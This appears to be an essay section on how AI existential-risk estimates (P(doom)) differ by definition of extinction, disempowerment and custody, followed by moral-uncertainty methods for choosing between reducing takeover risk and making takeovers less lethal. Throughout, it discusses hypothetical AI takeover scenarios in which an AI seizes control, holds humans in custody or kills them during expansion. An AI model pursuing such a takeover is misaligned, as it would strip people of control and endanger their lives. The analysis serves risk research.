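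A survey in February 2026, before a summit for leaders in AI safety and existential risk, also included a merged question. The organisers asked for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100", without the words "similarly" and "severe". Among the 59 people who agreed to have their answers published, the median was 25%, the mean was 34%, and answers ranged from 5% to 95%.

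The respondents' comments show that they were not all forecasting the same event. One put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which might not make the future bad. Another would not call it disempowerment if human preferences, after reflection, still had a major influence on the future. A third counted only futures in which few or none of our values survive, and a fourth wondered how much control most people have over their own time even today. If an AI kept humans in custody but filled the galaxy with things humans admire, some of these respondents would call it disempowerment and others would not.

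The sample is also narrow. A commenter on the results guessed that the people invited represented perhaps 30% of thinking about existential risk and AI safety. The choice of respondents can affect estimates even more than the wording of the question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean of 50.5% among people who had chosen to attend an event at Harvard on the subject, using a question adapted from the one that gave a mean of 16.2% among AI researchers.

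### Forecasts that count only deaths

The Forecasting Research Institute avoided the word "disempowerment" in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. According to Hadshar's summary of the results, a catastrophe meant that more than 10% of humans die within five years, and extinction meant that fewer than 5,000 people remain. The 169 participants included 80 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, mostly on short-term questions in politics and economics.

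The Forecasting Research Institute used a similar threshold when it surveyed another panel of experts between May and June 2026. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the experts' forecasts for two scenarios. AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant if progress is slow, but matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks if progress is rapid. The table shows each group's median forecast for an AI catastrophe.

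| Event and forecasters | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 10% die, superforecasters in 2022 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Over 10% die, AI experts in 2022 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Over 10% die, experts in 2026, slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Over 10% die, experts in 2026, rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Fewer than 5,000 left, superforecasters in 2022 | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
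| Fewer than 5,000 left, AI experts in 2022 | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

In 2022, the AI experts thought a catastrophe by 2100 was four times as likely as extinction. Nobody knows whether they or the superforecasters will prove more accurate. Forecasts for 2100 can't be scored yet, so the tournament rewarded participants for predicting what the others would say. Those who did this best also gave lower risks. The top fifth of the AI experts, only five people, gave a median of 0.24% for extinction by 2100. As Hadshar points out, the superforecasters may have been better at predicting others' answers only because they knew one another's views.

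None of these forecasts counts custody in itself. The next table shows which takeovers would count under each definition if they happened before the deadline.

| Result of the takeover | Extinction or disempowerment | Over 10% die in five years | Fewer than 5,000 left |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI kills everyone | yes | yes | yes |
| It keeps a thousand people in a space station | yes | yes | yes |
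| It kills 99% and keeps 80 million | yes | yes | no |
| It kills nobody and keeps everyone in comfort | depends on the respondent | no | no |

The space station scenario counts as extinction in the tournament, even though the species survives. If an AI allowed no births after 2050 but killed nobody, that would not count as extinction by 2100, because billions of people born before the ban would still be alive.

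These definitions matter when people compare the tournament with other estimates. Hadshar compares the superforecasters' 0.38% with Ord's estimate of 10% for existential catastrophe from AI by 2120, and notes that Ord's event is broader. Ord's figure is about 26 times higher. If only a quarter of his 10% were extinction, that part would still be nearly 7 times the superforecasters' figure. The definition may explain part of the gap, but much of it must come from different expectations about AI.

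A smaller project tested how far such disagreement depends on the question asked. For *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI for eight weeks in 2023. At the end, the sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 0.12%, and the concerned group's was 20%. The medians were closer, at 30% and 40% respectively, for a wider set of outcomes over the next thousand years, which included extinction, major falls in population and very low self-reported well-being.

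The wider question changed both the event and the time span, so the two medians cannot show which change mattered more. The time span probably mattered a lot, because the concerned group expected most of the danger before 2100, while the sceptics expected it to be spread more evenly over the thousand years. The sceptics' median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, compared with 2045 for the concerned group. Even the wider question would not count custody in which a large population reported being happy.

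### Takeover, death and a damaged future

Christiano published separate guesses for several events in 2023, after people misunderstood figures he had given on a podcast.

| Event | Probability |
|---|---|
| AI takeover | 22% |
| Most humans die because of a takeover | 11% |
| Most humans die within ten years of powerful AI, through takeover or otherwise | 20% |
| Humanity irreversibly damages its future within ten years of powerful AI | 46% |

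The 46% is the sum of 22% for takeover, 9% for deaths from other causes (such as more destructive wars) and 15% for other permanent mistakes (such as a human dystopia). Most people survive in more than half of the futures counted in the 46%. Christiano could therefore have given "the risk from AI" as 11%, 20%, 22% or 46% without changing his expectations.

He warned against taking the numbers too seriously, saying he might give 33% one day and 66% another. A reader also pointed out that the 11% covers only deaths within ten years of powerful AI. It excludes cases where an AI takes over and kills most people later, so the chance that a takeover eventually kills most people could be higher than 11 in 22.

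Ryan Greenblatt's notes for Redwood Research, from September 2025, start from the assumption that a takeover has already happened. He expects about 50% of people then alive to die and gives extinction a probability of about 25%. Most of his reasoning concerns whether an AI would let its industrial expansion kill people:

- He gives an 85% chance that the AI has at least a slight motive to keep humans alive, from its own preferences or from trade with others who care.
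- He gives a 20% chance that a slight motive would not be enough, because the AI is impatient, is racing other AIs or never gets round to such a minor goal. This leaves a chance of about 70% that the motive exists and suffices.
- There is perhaps a 30% chance that the motive is much stronger, and some chance that the AI doesn't want to expand quickly. Both make survival a little more likely.

He concludes that expansion would kill a large share of humanity in about 25% of takeovers and everyone in 15%. The possibility of an AI with the goal of killing people, or of doing something equivalent to them, adds 4 percentage points to the chance of extinction. Killing during the takeover itself adds 5, for a total of 24%, or roughly a quarter. If humanity survives, he still expects about 35% of people to die. The expected death toll is therefore 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35, or about half of humanity.

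With these ratios, Christiano's 22% chance of takeover can also be reported as 11%, the expected share of humanity killed by takeover, or as 5.5%, the probability of extinction from takeover. The 11% is an average over possible futures, not the probability of any one event. Bostrom's footnote allows P(doom) to be read as this kind of average.

The ratios are only guesses, and the first step matters most. One commenter on the notes put the chance that the AI would care even a little at no more than 10–15%. If everyone dies when it doesn't care, at least 85% of takeovers end in extinction, and the same 22% chance of takeover implies about a 19% chance of extinction.

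### Whether the death toll should change what people do

Greenblatt does not think such disagreements matter much in practice. He writes that, on typical worldviews, people should act in much the same way whether extinction after a takeover is 10% or 90% likely, because humans would lose power in either case and the future would probably be much worse than under human control. Christiano thinks the difference matters, but not very much for deciding what he should work on.

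Whether they are right depends on *s*. Let *q* be the probability that a takeover causes extinction, and suppose that the AI otherwise spares everyone. As a share of the gap between control and extinction, the expected loss from a takeover is then

1 − s(1 − q)

| View | *s* | Loss if *q* is 10% | Loss if *q* is 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 5.6 × 10^-14 | nearly 1 | nearly 1 |
| Presentism, 40 years in custody against 1,400 under control | 0.03 | 0.97 | nearly 1 |
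| Average | 0.43 | 0.61 | 0.96 |
| The parent who cares mostly about family | 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.93 |
| Presentism, equally long and good lives in both | 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

Greenblatt's conclusion holds on the total view and for a presentist who expects control to bring very long lives. It fails for the parent, for whom a takeover is nearly three times as bad at the higher figure as at the lower one. Preventing takeovers would then deserve nearly three times as much effort relative to other good causes, although it might remain the best use of an AI safety researcher's time.

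### What people mean by doom

Vladimir Nesov argued in 2025 that a 20% chance of "doom" is compatible with a 90–98% chance of existential catastrophe, because existential catastrophe also includes futures in which people survive but AIs take nearly everything. If an AI left humanity the solar system and kept the other reachable galaxies, many people would not call it doom, but the outcome would still fit Bostrom's definition of existential catastrophe. Nesov suspects that some people who state a low probability of doom also expect humanity to lose most of its future, without saying so.

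The 90–98% range depends on the assumption that AIs will probably take nearly everything, so it shows that the two figures can differ without establishing that the larger one is right. Some readers also rejected the distinction behind it. One had always understood P(doom) to mean the probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI, so a person could hold both figures only if they expected most of the danger to come from other sources. Another thought that people naturally judge disaster against their present situation, so losing galaxies that nobody owns is not comparable to being killed.

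Nesov's *Levels of Doom* distinguishes extinction, disempowerment and eutopia. Eutopia is a good future in which people have the resources and freedom to become as capable as they choose, with no permanent ceiling. Disempowerment is the hardest of the three to discuss, because some people assume it leads to extinction and others imagine it as pleasant. Many arguments for expecting extinction would still support expecting disempowerment if the AI cared slightly about people. Showing that an AI would probably spare humans therefore addresses only part of the concern for anyone who considers disempowerment nearly as bad as extinction.

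David Denkenberger polled EA Forum readers on the mildest scenario they would still call doom, listing scenarios in order of severity from mass suffering to a future in which everyone gains but inequality grows. About 80% of the 21 people who answered did not count disempowerment as doom. Even with a random sample, 21 answers would be compatible with a true figure anywhere from about 60% to 92%, and these respondents chose to take part. One of them disputed whether the middle scenarios were stable enough to consider. Human welfare also rose rapidly in the disempowerment scenarios, so the poll gives little evidence about whether people would count harsher custody as doom.

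In his own answers, Denkenberger put the chance of mass loss of life from advanced AI at 15%, and the chance of disempowerment without mass loss of life at 60%. His P(doom) is therefore 15% if only mass death counts and 75% if disempowerment also counts.

Conversely, people can give very different figures for P(doom) while nearly agreeing on the chance of extinction. Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, said on a podcast that his P(doom) was about 12% and that he put extinction by 2050 at 9% or more. A listener who thought Buterin was overconfident about extinction gave figures of 60% for doom and 10% for extinction by 2050.

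### Reading an estimate

The event that an estimate refers to often changes when someone repeats the number. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) presents a list from Wikipedia as experts' estimates of the risk of human extinction, although Wikipedia defines P(doom) as the probability of "existentially catastrophic outcomes". The list gives 50% for Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, and readers cannot tell whether that figure includes custody. Similarly, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, September 2026) mentions extinction in its title but quotes Christiano on a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", which could mean custody as easily as extinction.

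The original statement is sometimes vague too. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) reports that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, sees a 10–25% chance of something going "really quite catastrophically wrong" for human civilisation as a whole. Both a pandemic that terrorists designed with AI and a takeover that killed nobody would fit that description. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's estimate of a 20% chance that AI "turns out catastrophic" is no more specific.

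AI risk estimates cover time spans from a few years to forever. Greenblatt counts a takeover as extinction if it kills every human within 300 years, so an AI that kept people comfortable for 250 years and then killed them all would count. If that takeover happened in 2040, it would not count as extinction in a forecast that ended in 2100. A person's estimate with no end date should be at least as high as their estimate for this century. Comparing it with someone else's ten-year forecast can make the two people seem to disagree when they don't.

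AI risk estimates also depend on whose deaths they count. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its 2026 panel about people alive at the start of a five-year period, so new births could not offset deaths. Unlike Greenblatt, most forecasters do not say how they would count people whom an AI scans into software. No estimate described here counts losses or gains to the AI's own minds.

Whether an estimate counts takeover or extinction can reverse a comparison. In September 2026, CBS News's *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) reported a warning that Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* places within the next ten years. The researcher's 10% sounds less alarming than Christiano's 22% from 2023, but Christiano's figure was for takeover. With Greenblatt's ratios, a 22% chance of takeover implies only a 5.5% chance of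 extinction, while a 10% chance of extinction through takeover implies a 40% chance of takeover.

### Wording and values

A question that combines AI custody with extinction suits someone who thinks the two are almost equally bad, while a forecast of deaths suits someone who cares mainly about people now alive. The choice of event might therefore seem to reveal the forecaster's moral theory. One of Nesov's readers similarly guessed that the people who first worked on existential risk cared unusually much about the distant future, and that newcomers who cared less about it changed what P(doom) meant.

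This inference is weak for individuals. People who answer a survey don't choose its wording, and those who write it may have practical reasons for their choice. A tournament needs events that observers can verify, and counting the dead is much easier than deciding whether humanity has permanently lost its potential. Repeating an older question word for word allows comparison with earlier answers, whatever its writers now think of it. Greenblatt is a clear counterexample, since he estimates how many living people would die but says the number matters little because of the loss of the wider future.

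We also can't infer from someone's ethical view whether they will count custody with extinction. A presentist who expects 1,400 years of life under control and 40 in custody could count the two together, because *s* is only 0.03. Someone who holds the total view could leave custody out because they expect a misaligned AI to build a wonderful civilisation. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* gives this possibility as a reason to doubt that disempowerment would be a catastrophe.

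A forecaster's choices between risks would be better evidence. Suppose someone believes there is a 20% chance that an AI will take over and kill everyone. They can either lower that chance to 19%, with humans keeping control otherwise, or make the AI spare everyone in a certain share of takeovers. If *s* is 0.75, the two options are equally good when the AI spares everyone in about 7% of takeovers. On the total view, even sparing everyone in every takeover would be worth much less than lowering the chance of takeover to 19%. Two people with the same P(doom) could therefore choose different options.

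## Choosing when unsure which view is right

Nobody can be sure which of these views is correct, but funders of AI safety work still have to choose between projects. Suppose a funder can afford only one of two. Project A makes AI systems more likely to spare humans if they take over, which moves 10 percentage points of probability from extinction to custody. Project B makes takeover less likely, which moves 1 percentage point from takeover to control. Half of the takeovers it prevents would have ended in extinction and half in custody.

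As a share of the gap between extinction and control, A gains 0.10*s*. B gains 0.01 × (1 − 0.5*s*), because half of the takeovers it prevents would have left people in custody. A is better when

0.10s > 0.01 × (1 − 0.5s)

which holds when *s* is above about 0.095.

| View | *s* | Gain from A | Gain from B | Better project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical level of 60 | −3 × 10^-14 | just below 0 | 1% | B |
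| Total | 5.6 × 10^-14 | almost 0 | 1% | B |
| Presentism, 40 years in custody against 1,400 under control | 0.03 | 0.3% | 0.99% | B |
| The enthusiast for settling space | 0.09 | 0.9% | 0.96% | B, narrowly |
| Average | 0.43 | 4.3% | 0.79% | A |
| Presentism, the same years discounted at 3% | 0.56 | 5.6% | 0.72% | A |
| The parent who cares mostly about family | 0.75 | 7.5% | 0.63% | A |
| Presentism, equally long and good lives in both | 1 | 10% | 0.5% | A |

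The threshold depends on what the projects can achieve. If A moved only 1 point, *s* would have to exceed two thirds. A view with critical levels from 0 to 60 can't rank custody against extinction, but it still favours B because B scores higher at every level in that range.

Suppose the funder's credence, or degree of confidence, is 40% in the total view, 40% in a presentist view and 20% in the average view. On this presentist view, people in custody live as long as free people would, but captivity makes their lives a tenth less valuable, so *s* is 0.9.

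### Following the likeliest view

The simplest method, which philosophers call My Favourite Theory, is to act on whichever theory one finds most credible. Here the total view and presentism tie, and a trivial distinction can break the tie. If the funder divides presentism into two slightly different versions and gives each 20%, the total view becomes the favourite and the funder chooses B. If the funder divides the total view instead, presentism becomes the favourite and the funder chooses A.

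In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) think this problem defeats the method. Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman had proposed treating two theories as one only if a person is certain never to face a choice on which the theories disagree. That would split almost every theory into many. Suppose someone has 2% credence in utilitarianism and 1% in each of 98 versions of prioritarianism, which differ slightly in how much extra weight they give the worst off. The method would follow utilitarianism, even in a choice where all 98 versions oppose it. Gustafsson and Torpman also have a rule for ties, which forbids following a theory that the person has violated more recently than its rival. A funder who arbitrarily chose B once would have to keep following the total view.

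A related method, My Favourite Option, picks the option most likely to be right. Here that is A, which has a 60% chance of being right however the funder divides the theories. But this method ignores how much is at stake. In one case in *Moral Uncertainty*, Susan doesn't know whether chimpanzee welfare matters. She has one option that is slightly wrong either way, and two others that are each fine on one view and extremely wrong on the other. The slightly wrong option seems the sensible choice, yet both methods rule it out because it is certainly not the best.

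### Expected value in a common unit

MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord prefer to treat moral uncertainty like uncertainty about facts. They multiply the value each theory gives an option by the credence in that theory, add up the results, and choose the option with the highest sum. They call this maximising expected choiceworthiness. In support, they describe someone who would not eat a chicken if chickens were persons, but is unsure whether they are. She can't tell whether she is unsure what chickens experience or unsure what makes something a person. It would be odd if she had to find out which before deciding whether to eat the chicken.

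The method needs a common unit of value. Greaves and Ord, in *Moral uncertainty about population axiology*, describe a natural one for presentism and the total view. Both views can give the same value to a unit of welfare for someone now alive, and disagree only about whether other people count. On presentism, the gap between extinction and control is 3.6 × 10^11 in that unit, and A beats B by about 3 × 10^10. On the total view, B beats A by 9 × 10^29. This difference is large enough to determine the result, so the funder chooses B. If the funder were unsure only between these two views, B would win at any credence in the total view above about one in thirty quintillion.

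The average view is harder to include because its exchange rate with the total view depends on population size. In a world of *n* people, one more unit of welfare for one person raises total welfare by 1 and average welfare by 1/*n*. If those two changes are equally valuable, a unit of average welfare is worth *n* units of total welfare. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord point out that the total view determines nearly every practical decision if the theories are matched in a world with one person, while the average view does if they are matched in a world of 10^100 people.

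The choice between the two projects also depends on which world is used to match the theories. On the average view, A beats B by 2.45 points. With the funder's credences, A wins overall if the matching world has more than about 7 × 10^29 people. Matching the theories at the population of custody, 10^17, therefore favors B, while matching them at the population of control, 10^30, favors A. Neither theory determines which world to use.

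Some philosophers conclude that comparisons of value between moral theories are meaningless. Others think that each theory comes in many versions, and that everything matters a million times more in some versions than in others, so a person needs credences in the versions too. On a more permissive view, everyone must settle on some exchange rate between theories, but many rates are reasonable. Two funders with the same credences and forecasts could then choose different projects without either making a mistake.

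### Why large numbers favour the total view

Greaves and Ord show that the total view's advantage doesn't depend on a particular set of figures. Suppose someone has some credence in the total view, however small, divides the rest among the average view, variable-value views, presentism and necessitarianism, and uses fixed exchange rates between the theories. In three kinds of choice, expected moral value then ranks the options as the total view does once enough people are involved.

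One choice is whether to add a person with a good but below-average life. If *n* people have average welfare *a* and the new person has welfare *w*, the total rises by *w*, however many people there already are. The average changes by (w − a)/(n + 1), which shrinks towards zero as *n* grows. The loss on variable-value views also shrinks towards zero, and the other two views give the addition no weight. In a large enough population, the fixed gain of *w* therefore outweighs all the opposing losses, even when multiplied by a tiny credence in the total view.

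The other two choices are whether to accept a small risk of extinction for a benefit now, and whether to make a sacrifice now to settle other planets. In both, the amount at stake on the total view grows without limit as the future population grows. The amount at stake on the opposing views is limited, because the loss to present people is fixed and an average can change only so much. Once the total view's preferred option is ahead, further population growth only increases its lead.

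Splitting one's credence between the total and average views therefore favours the total view in large populations, whereas Hurka's variable-value views follow the average view there.

The same reasoning applies to the funder's choice if the population under control grows while the population under custody stays at 10^17. The total view's preference for B then grows without limit, while presentism and the average view favour A by limited amounts. Expected value therefore follows the total view, whichever project that view prefers. If free humanity never left Earth, *s* on the total view would be 0.56, and that view would favour A.

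The result rests on several assumptions. It concerns only theories that can rank any two outcomes, without cycles, and give them cardinal values. This excludes critical-range views. The theories must also give an outcome the same value whether or not it comes about, though Greaves and Ord think that dropping this condition would not change the result. The exchange rates must not vary with the size of the population. Greaves and Ord have no proof that every plausible theory would be outweighed. But a theory could avoid being outweighed in the extinction case only if it favoured the risky option more and more strongly, without limit, as the threatened population grew.

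Critical-level views are the exception, because their values also grow with the number of people. Splitting credence among several such views has the same effect as putting all of it in one view whose critical level is their average, weighted by credence. The total view counts as having a critical level of zero. For example, 40% credence in the total view and 10% in a view with a critical level of 60 have the same effect as 50% credence in a view with a critical level of 12. Strictly, this combined view determines the choice when populations are large.

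This can give custody negative expected value. If the funder had five times as much credence in a critical level of 60 as in the total view, the combined level would be 50, equal to the welfare of people in the illustrative custody. With any more credence in the critical-level view, Project A would do harm. If welfare under custody were 20 instead of 50, Project A would do harm once the funder had more than half as much credence in the critical-level view as in the total view. Project B would stay worthwhile as long as the combined level was below 90.

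Mogensen points out that credence in the average view might cancel some of this effect, because lives below a positive critical level can still raise an average that miserable animals have lowered. But whether the two effects cancel depends on the exchange rate between the theories.

Greaves and Ord also ask whether real populations are large enough for the result to matter. In one example, humanity lasts another million years with 7 billion people per century, and the present generation gives up 0.1% of its lifetime welfare to lower the risk of extinction by one in 100,000. If present people's welfare counts equally on both views, the sacrifice's net gain on the total view is 99 times its net loss on a person-affecting view. Anyone whose credence in the total view is more than about 1% of their credence in the person-affecting view should therefore accept the sacrifice.

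In one example, humanity settles space and founds 100,000 colonies, each lasting 200,000 years with a tenth of Earth's population and half its quality of life. To make this possible, present people give up a tenth of their quality of life for a century. The total welfare gained is then 100 million times the welfare lost.

### The charge of fanaticism

A method is fanatical if a tiny credence in a theory with enormous stakes can settle every decision. Greaves and Ord accept that fanaticism is sometimes a good reason to reject a method. If someone is more than 99.9999% sure that setting cats on fire for fun is extremely bad, their tiny remaining credence that it is wonderful should not decide what they do. They compare such cases to Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger asks for your wallet and promises any finite reward you name. However little you believe him, a large enough promised reward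 gives handing over the wallet the highest expected value.

They reply that most decisions about population are more like buying house insurance, which is sensible even when the chance of a claim is well under 1%. Given the state of the debate, they think an honest enquirer should have a combined credence of at least about 1% in total and critical-level views. They add that, in their three realistic cases, these views override only fairly mild preferences. Most people already think extinction would be very bad, and few strongly object to settling space.

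The funder's 40% credence in the total view is far higher than any reasonable credence in the mugger's claim. But the opposing preference is strong here. Project A prevents an expected 800 million deaths among people now alive, and B prevents 40 million. Choosing B means accepting 760 million more expected deaths, a far greater sacrifice than 0.1% of everyone's welfare. MacAskill mentions special obligations to people in the present as a reason to favour work on survival, but he counts permanent disempowerment as a failure to survive. By that definition Project A is not work on survival, although it would save far more of the people we have those obligations to.

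Greaves and Ord are less comfortable with another implication of using expected value, which is that even a minute credence in total and critical-level views leads to a version of the repugnant conclusion, with lives barely above the combined critical level. They think this does resemble Pascal's mugging and may justify changing the method, but only for very small probabilities of very high stakes. They also grant that rejecting the whole method because of their results is not unreasonable.

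*Moral Uncertainty* offers the more general defence that fanaticism also arises when people are unsure only about facts, as when someone has a tiny credence that going to church leads to an infinitely good heaven. Whatever solves the problem there will probably solve it for moral theories too. Makins, in *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, attributes the problem to how the method assigns values, and suggests asking how much one would want an option if a theory were true. A funder who imagined that the total view was true might not want B nearly 10^19 times as much as they would want A if presentism were true.

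### Giving each view an equal say

Fanaticism can also be avoided by rescaling the theories so that none has higher stakes overall. The easiest way is to give the gap between extinction and control the same size on every theory. The funder can then average *s*:

0.4 × 0 + 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.43 ≈ 0.45

A gains 4.5% of the gap and B gains 0.78%, so A is nearly six times as good. B would be the better choice only if credence in the total view rose to about 87%, with the rest still divided two to one between presentism and the average view.

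Averaging *s* in this way is a mistake when the uncertainty is about facts within one theory. Suppose a presentist expects 40 more years of life under custody, and thinks 40 and 1,400 years are equally likely under control. The two values of *s* are 1 and 0.03, and their average of about 0.51 would make A the better choice. But a year of life is worth the same in both cases, so the presentist should average the years first. The expected remaining life under control is then 720 years, so *s* is 40/720, or about 0.06, and B is the better choice.

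Ted Lockhart proposed a similar rule, under which the best option available in any decision has the same value on every theory, and so does the worst. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord object that a rule based only on extremes gives too much influence to theories that sort everything into two classes. Suppose someone is almost certain of a form of utilitarianism whose worst possible outcome is 10 billion people in agony, but has a credence of one in a hundred million that lying is absolutely wrong. If the rule is applied across all possible choices, a lie is as bad on the absolutist theory as those 10 billion lives of agony are on the utilitarian one. The person should then refuse to lie to a murderer at the door.

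They recommend variance normalisation for theories that have no common unit. For each theory, one subtracts the mean of the options' values from each value, then divides by the standard deviation. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, which is the average squared distance of the values from their mean. The table shows the normalised values for the funder's choice, with a third option of funding neither project.

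| Option | Total view | Presentist view | Average view | Sum weighted by credence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project A | −0.71 | 1.41 | 1.39 | 0.56 |
| Project B | 1.41 | −0.64 | −0.49 | 0.21 |
| Neither | −0.71 | −0.77 | −0.91 | −0.77 |

Project A wins. If A and B were the only options, the difference between them would be the same size on every theory, and A would win by 60% to 40%. Mogensen observes that the total view can therefore never swamp another theory in a choice between two options, however many people are at stake. Greaves and Ord's result doesn't apply, because the exchange rate now changes with the population.

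The weakness of this approach is that its result depends on which options are listed. Suppose the funder could also do the reverse of A, moving 10 points of probability from custody to extinction. No view recommends this, yet adding it gives B a score of 0.76 and A only 0.59, so under this approach the funder should switch to B. On the total view, the new option is hardly different from A or from doing nothing. On the other two views it is terrible, so including it makes the difference between A and B look small on those views.

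One could avoid this by calculating the variance over all conceivable options, not just the available ones. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord prefer the available options because nobody can list all the conceivable ones, but they say they are not confident in this choice.

The choice between a common unit and equal say also matters when only some theories are comparable. The funder could first combine presentism and the total view in their common unit, which favours B, and then give the combined view 80% of the say and the average view 20%. B would win, and the 40% credence in presentism would count towards B even though presentism counts against it. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord reject this kind of staged procedure because becoming less confident in a theory can then lead someone to choose the option it favours.

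Gustafsson argues in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* that methods which avoid comparing value between theories can recommend a series of choices that is worse according to every theory. Suppose someone divides their credence equally among three theories and faces three decisions. In each decision, two theories favour one option by 1 unit, and the remaining theory, a different one each time, favours the other option by 10. My Favourite Option and variance normalisation both recommend the option that two theories favour each time. According to each theory, these three choices together gain 2 units and lose 10 compared with choosing the other option every time.

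### Bargaining in a moral parliament

*The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) develops an idea that Bostrom (2009) had sketched as a metaphor. Each theory gets delegates in an imaginary parliament, in proportion to one's credence in it. The funder's parliament would have 40 delegates for the total view, 40 for presentism and 20 for the average view. The delegates bargain and then vote. Each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes, so even a large majority has a reason to offer the minority concessions.

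Without a bargain, A has a 60% chance of winning the vote and B has a 40% chance. But suppose the funder can divide the money, and each project achieves 70% of its full benefit with half the budget. Funding both then gives the total view's delegates 70% of B's benefit, compared with an expected 40% from the vote. The presentists get 6.7% of their gap instead of 5.6%, and the average view's delegates get 3.5% instead of 2.9%. All 100 delegates do better by agreeing to fund both.

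In Newberry and Ord's version, the option with the most votes wins, so an option with very little support can't win by luck. The delegates still believe that chance will settle the vote, so they bargain seriously. If the funder couldn't divide the money and the delegates struck no deal, A would win.

*Wheeling and dealing* (Plant, 2022) describes a version that divides one's resources, instead of votes, among the theories. If each theory's share were spent separately, without bargaining, 60% of the budget would go to A and 40% to B. Plant notes that Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, who worked out a technical account of such bargaining, tentatively judged it inferior to the leading alternative.

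Delegates in a parliament can also trade across decisions. The total view's delegates might give up B in return for support on a later question where they see more at stake. This works only if the parliament considers the decisions together. If it takes each one separately, it can choose a series of options that every theory ranks below another available series. Considering every decision of a lifetime at once would avoid this problem, but nobody could work out what the parliament would decide.

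Separate votes can also be intransitive, with majorities preferring option A to B, B to C, and C to A. Newberry and Ord think avoiding fanaticism almost requires accepting this. They cite Beckstead's finding that every approach to uncertainty is problematically reckless, problematically timid, or intransitive across choices.
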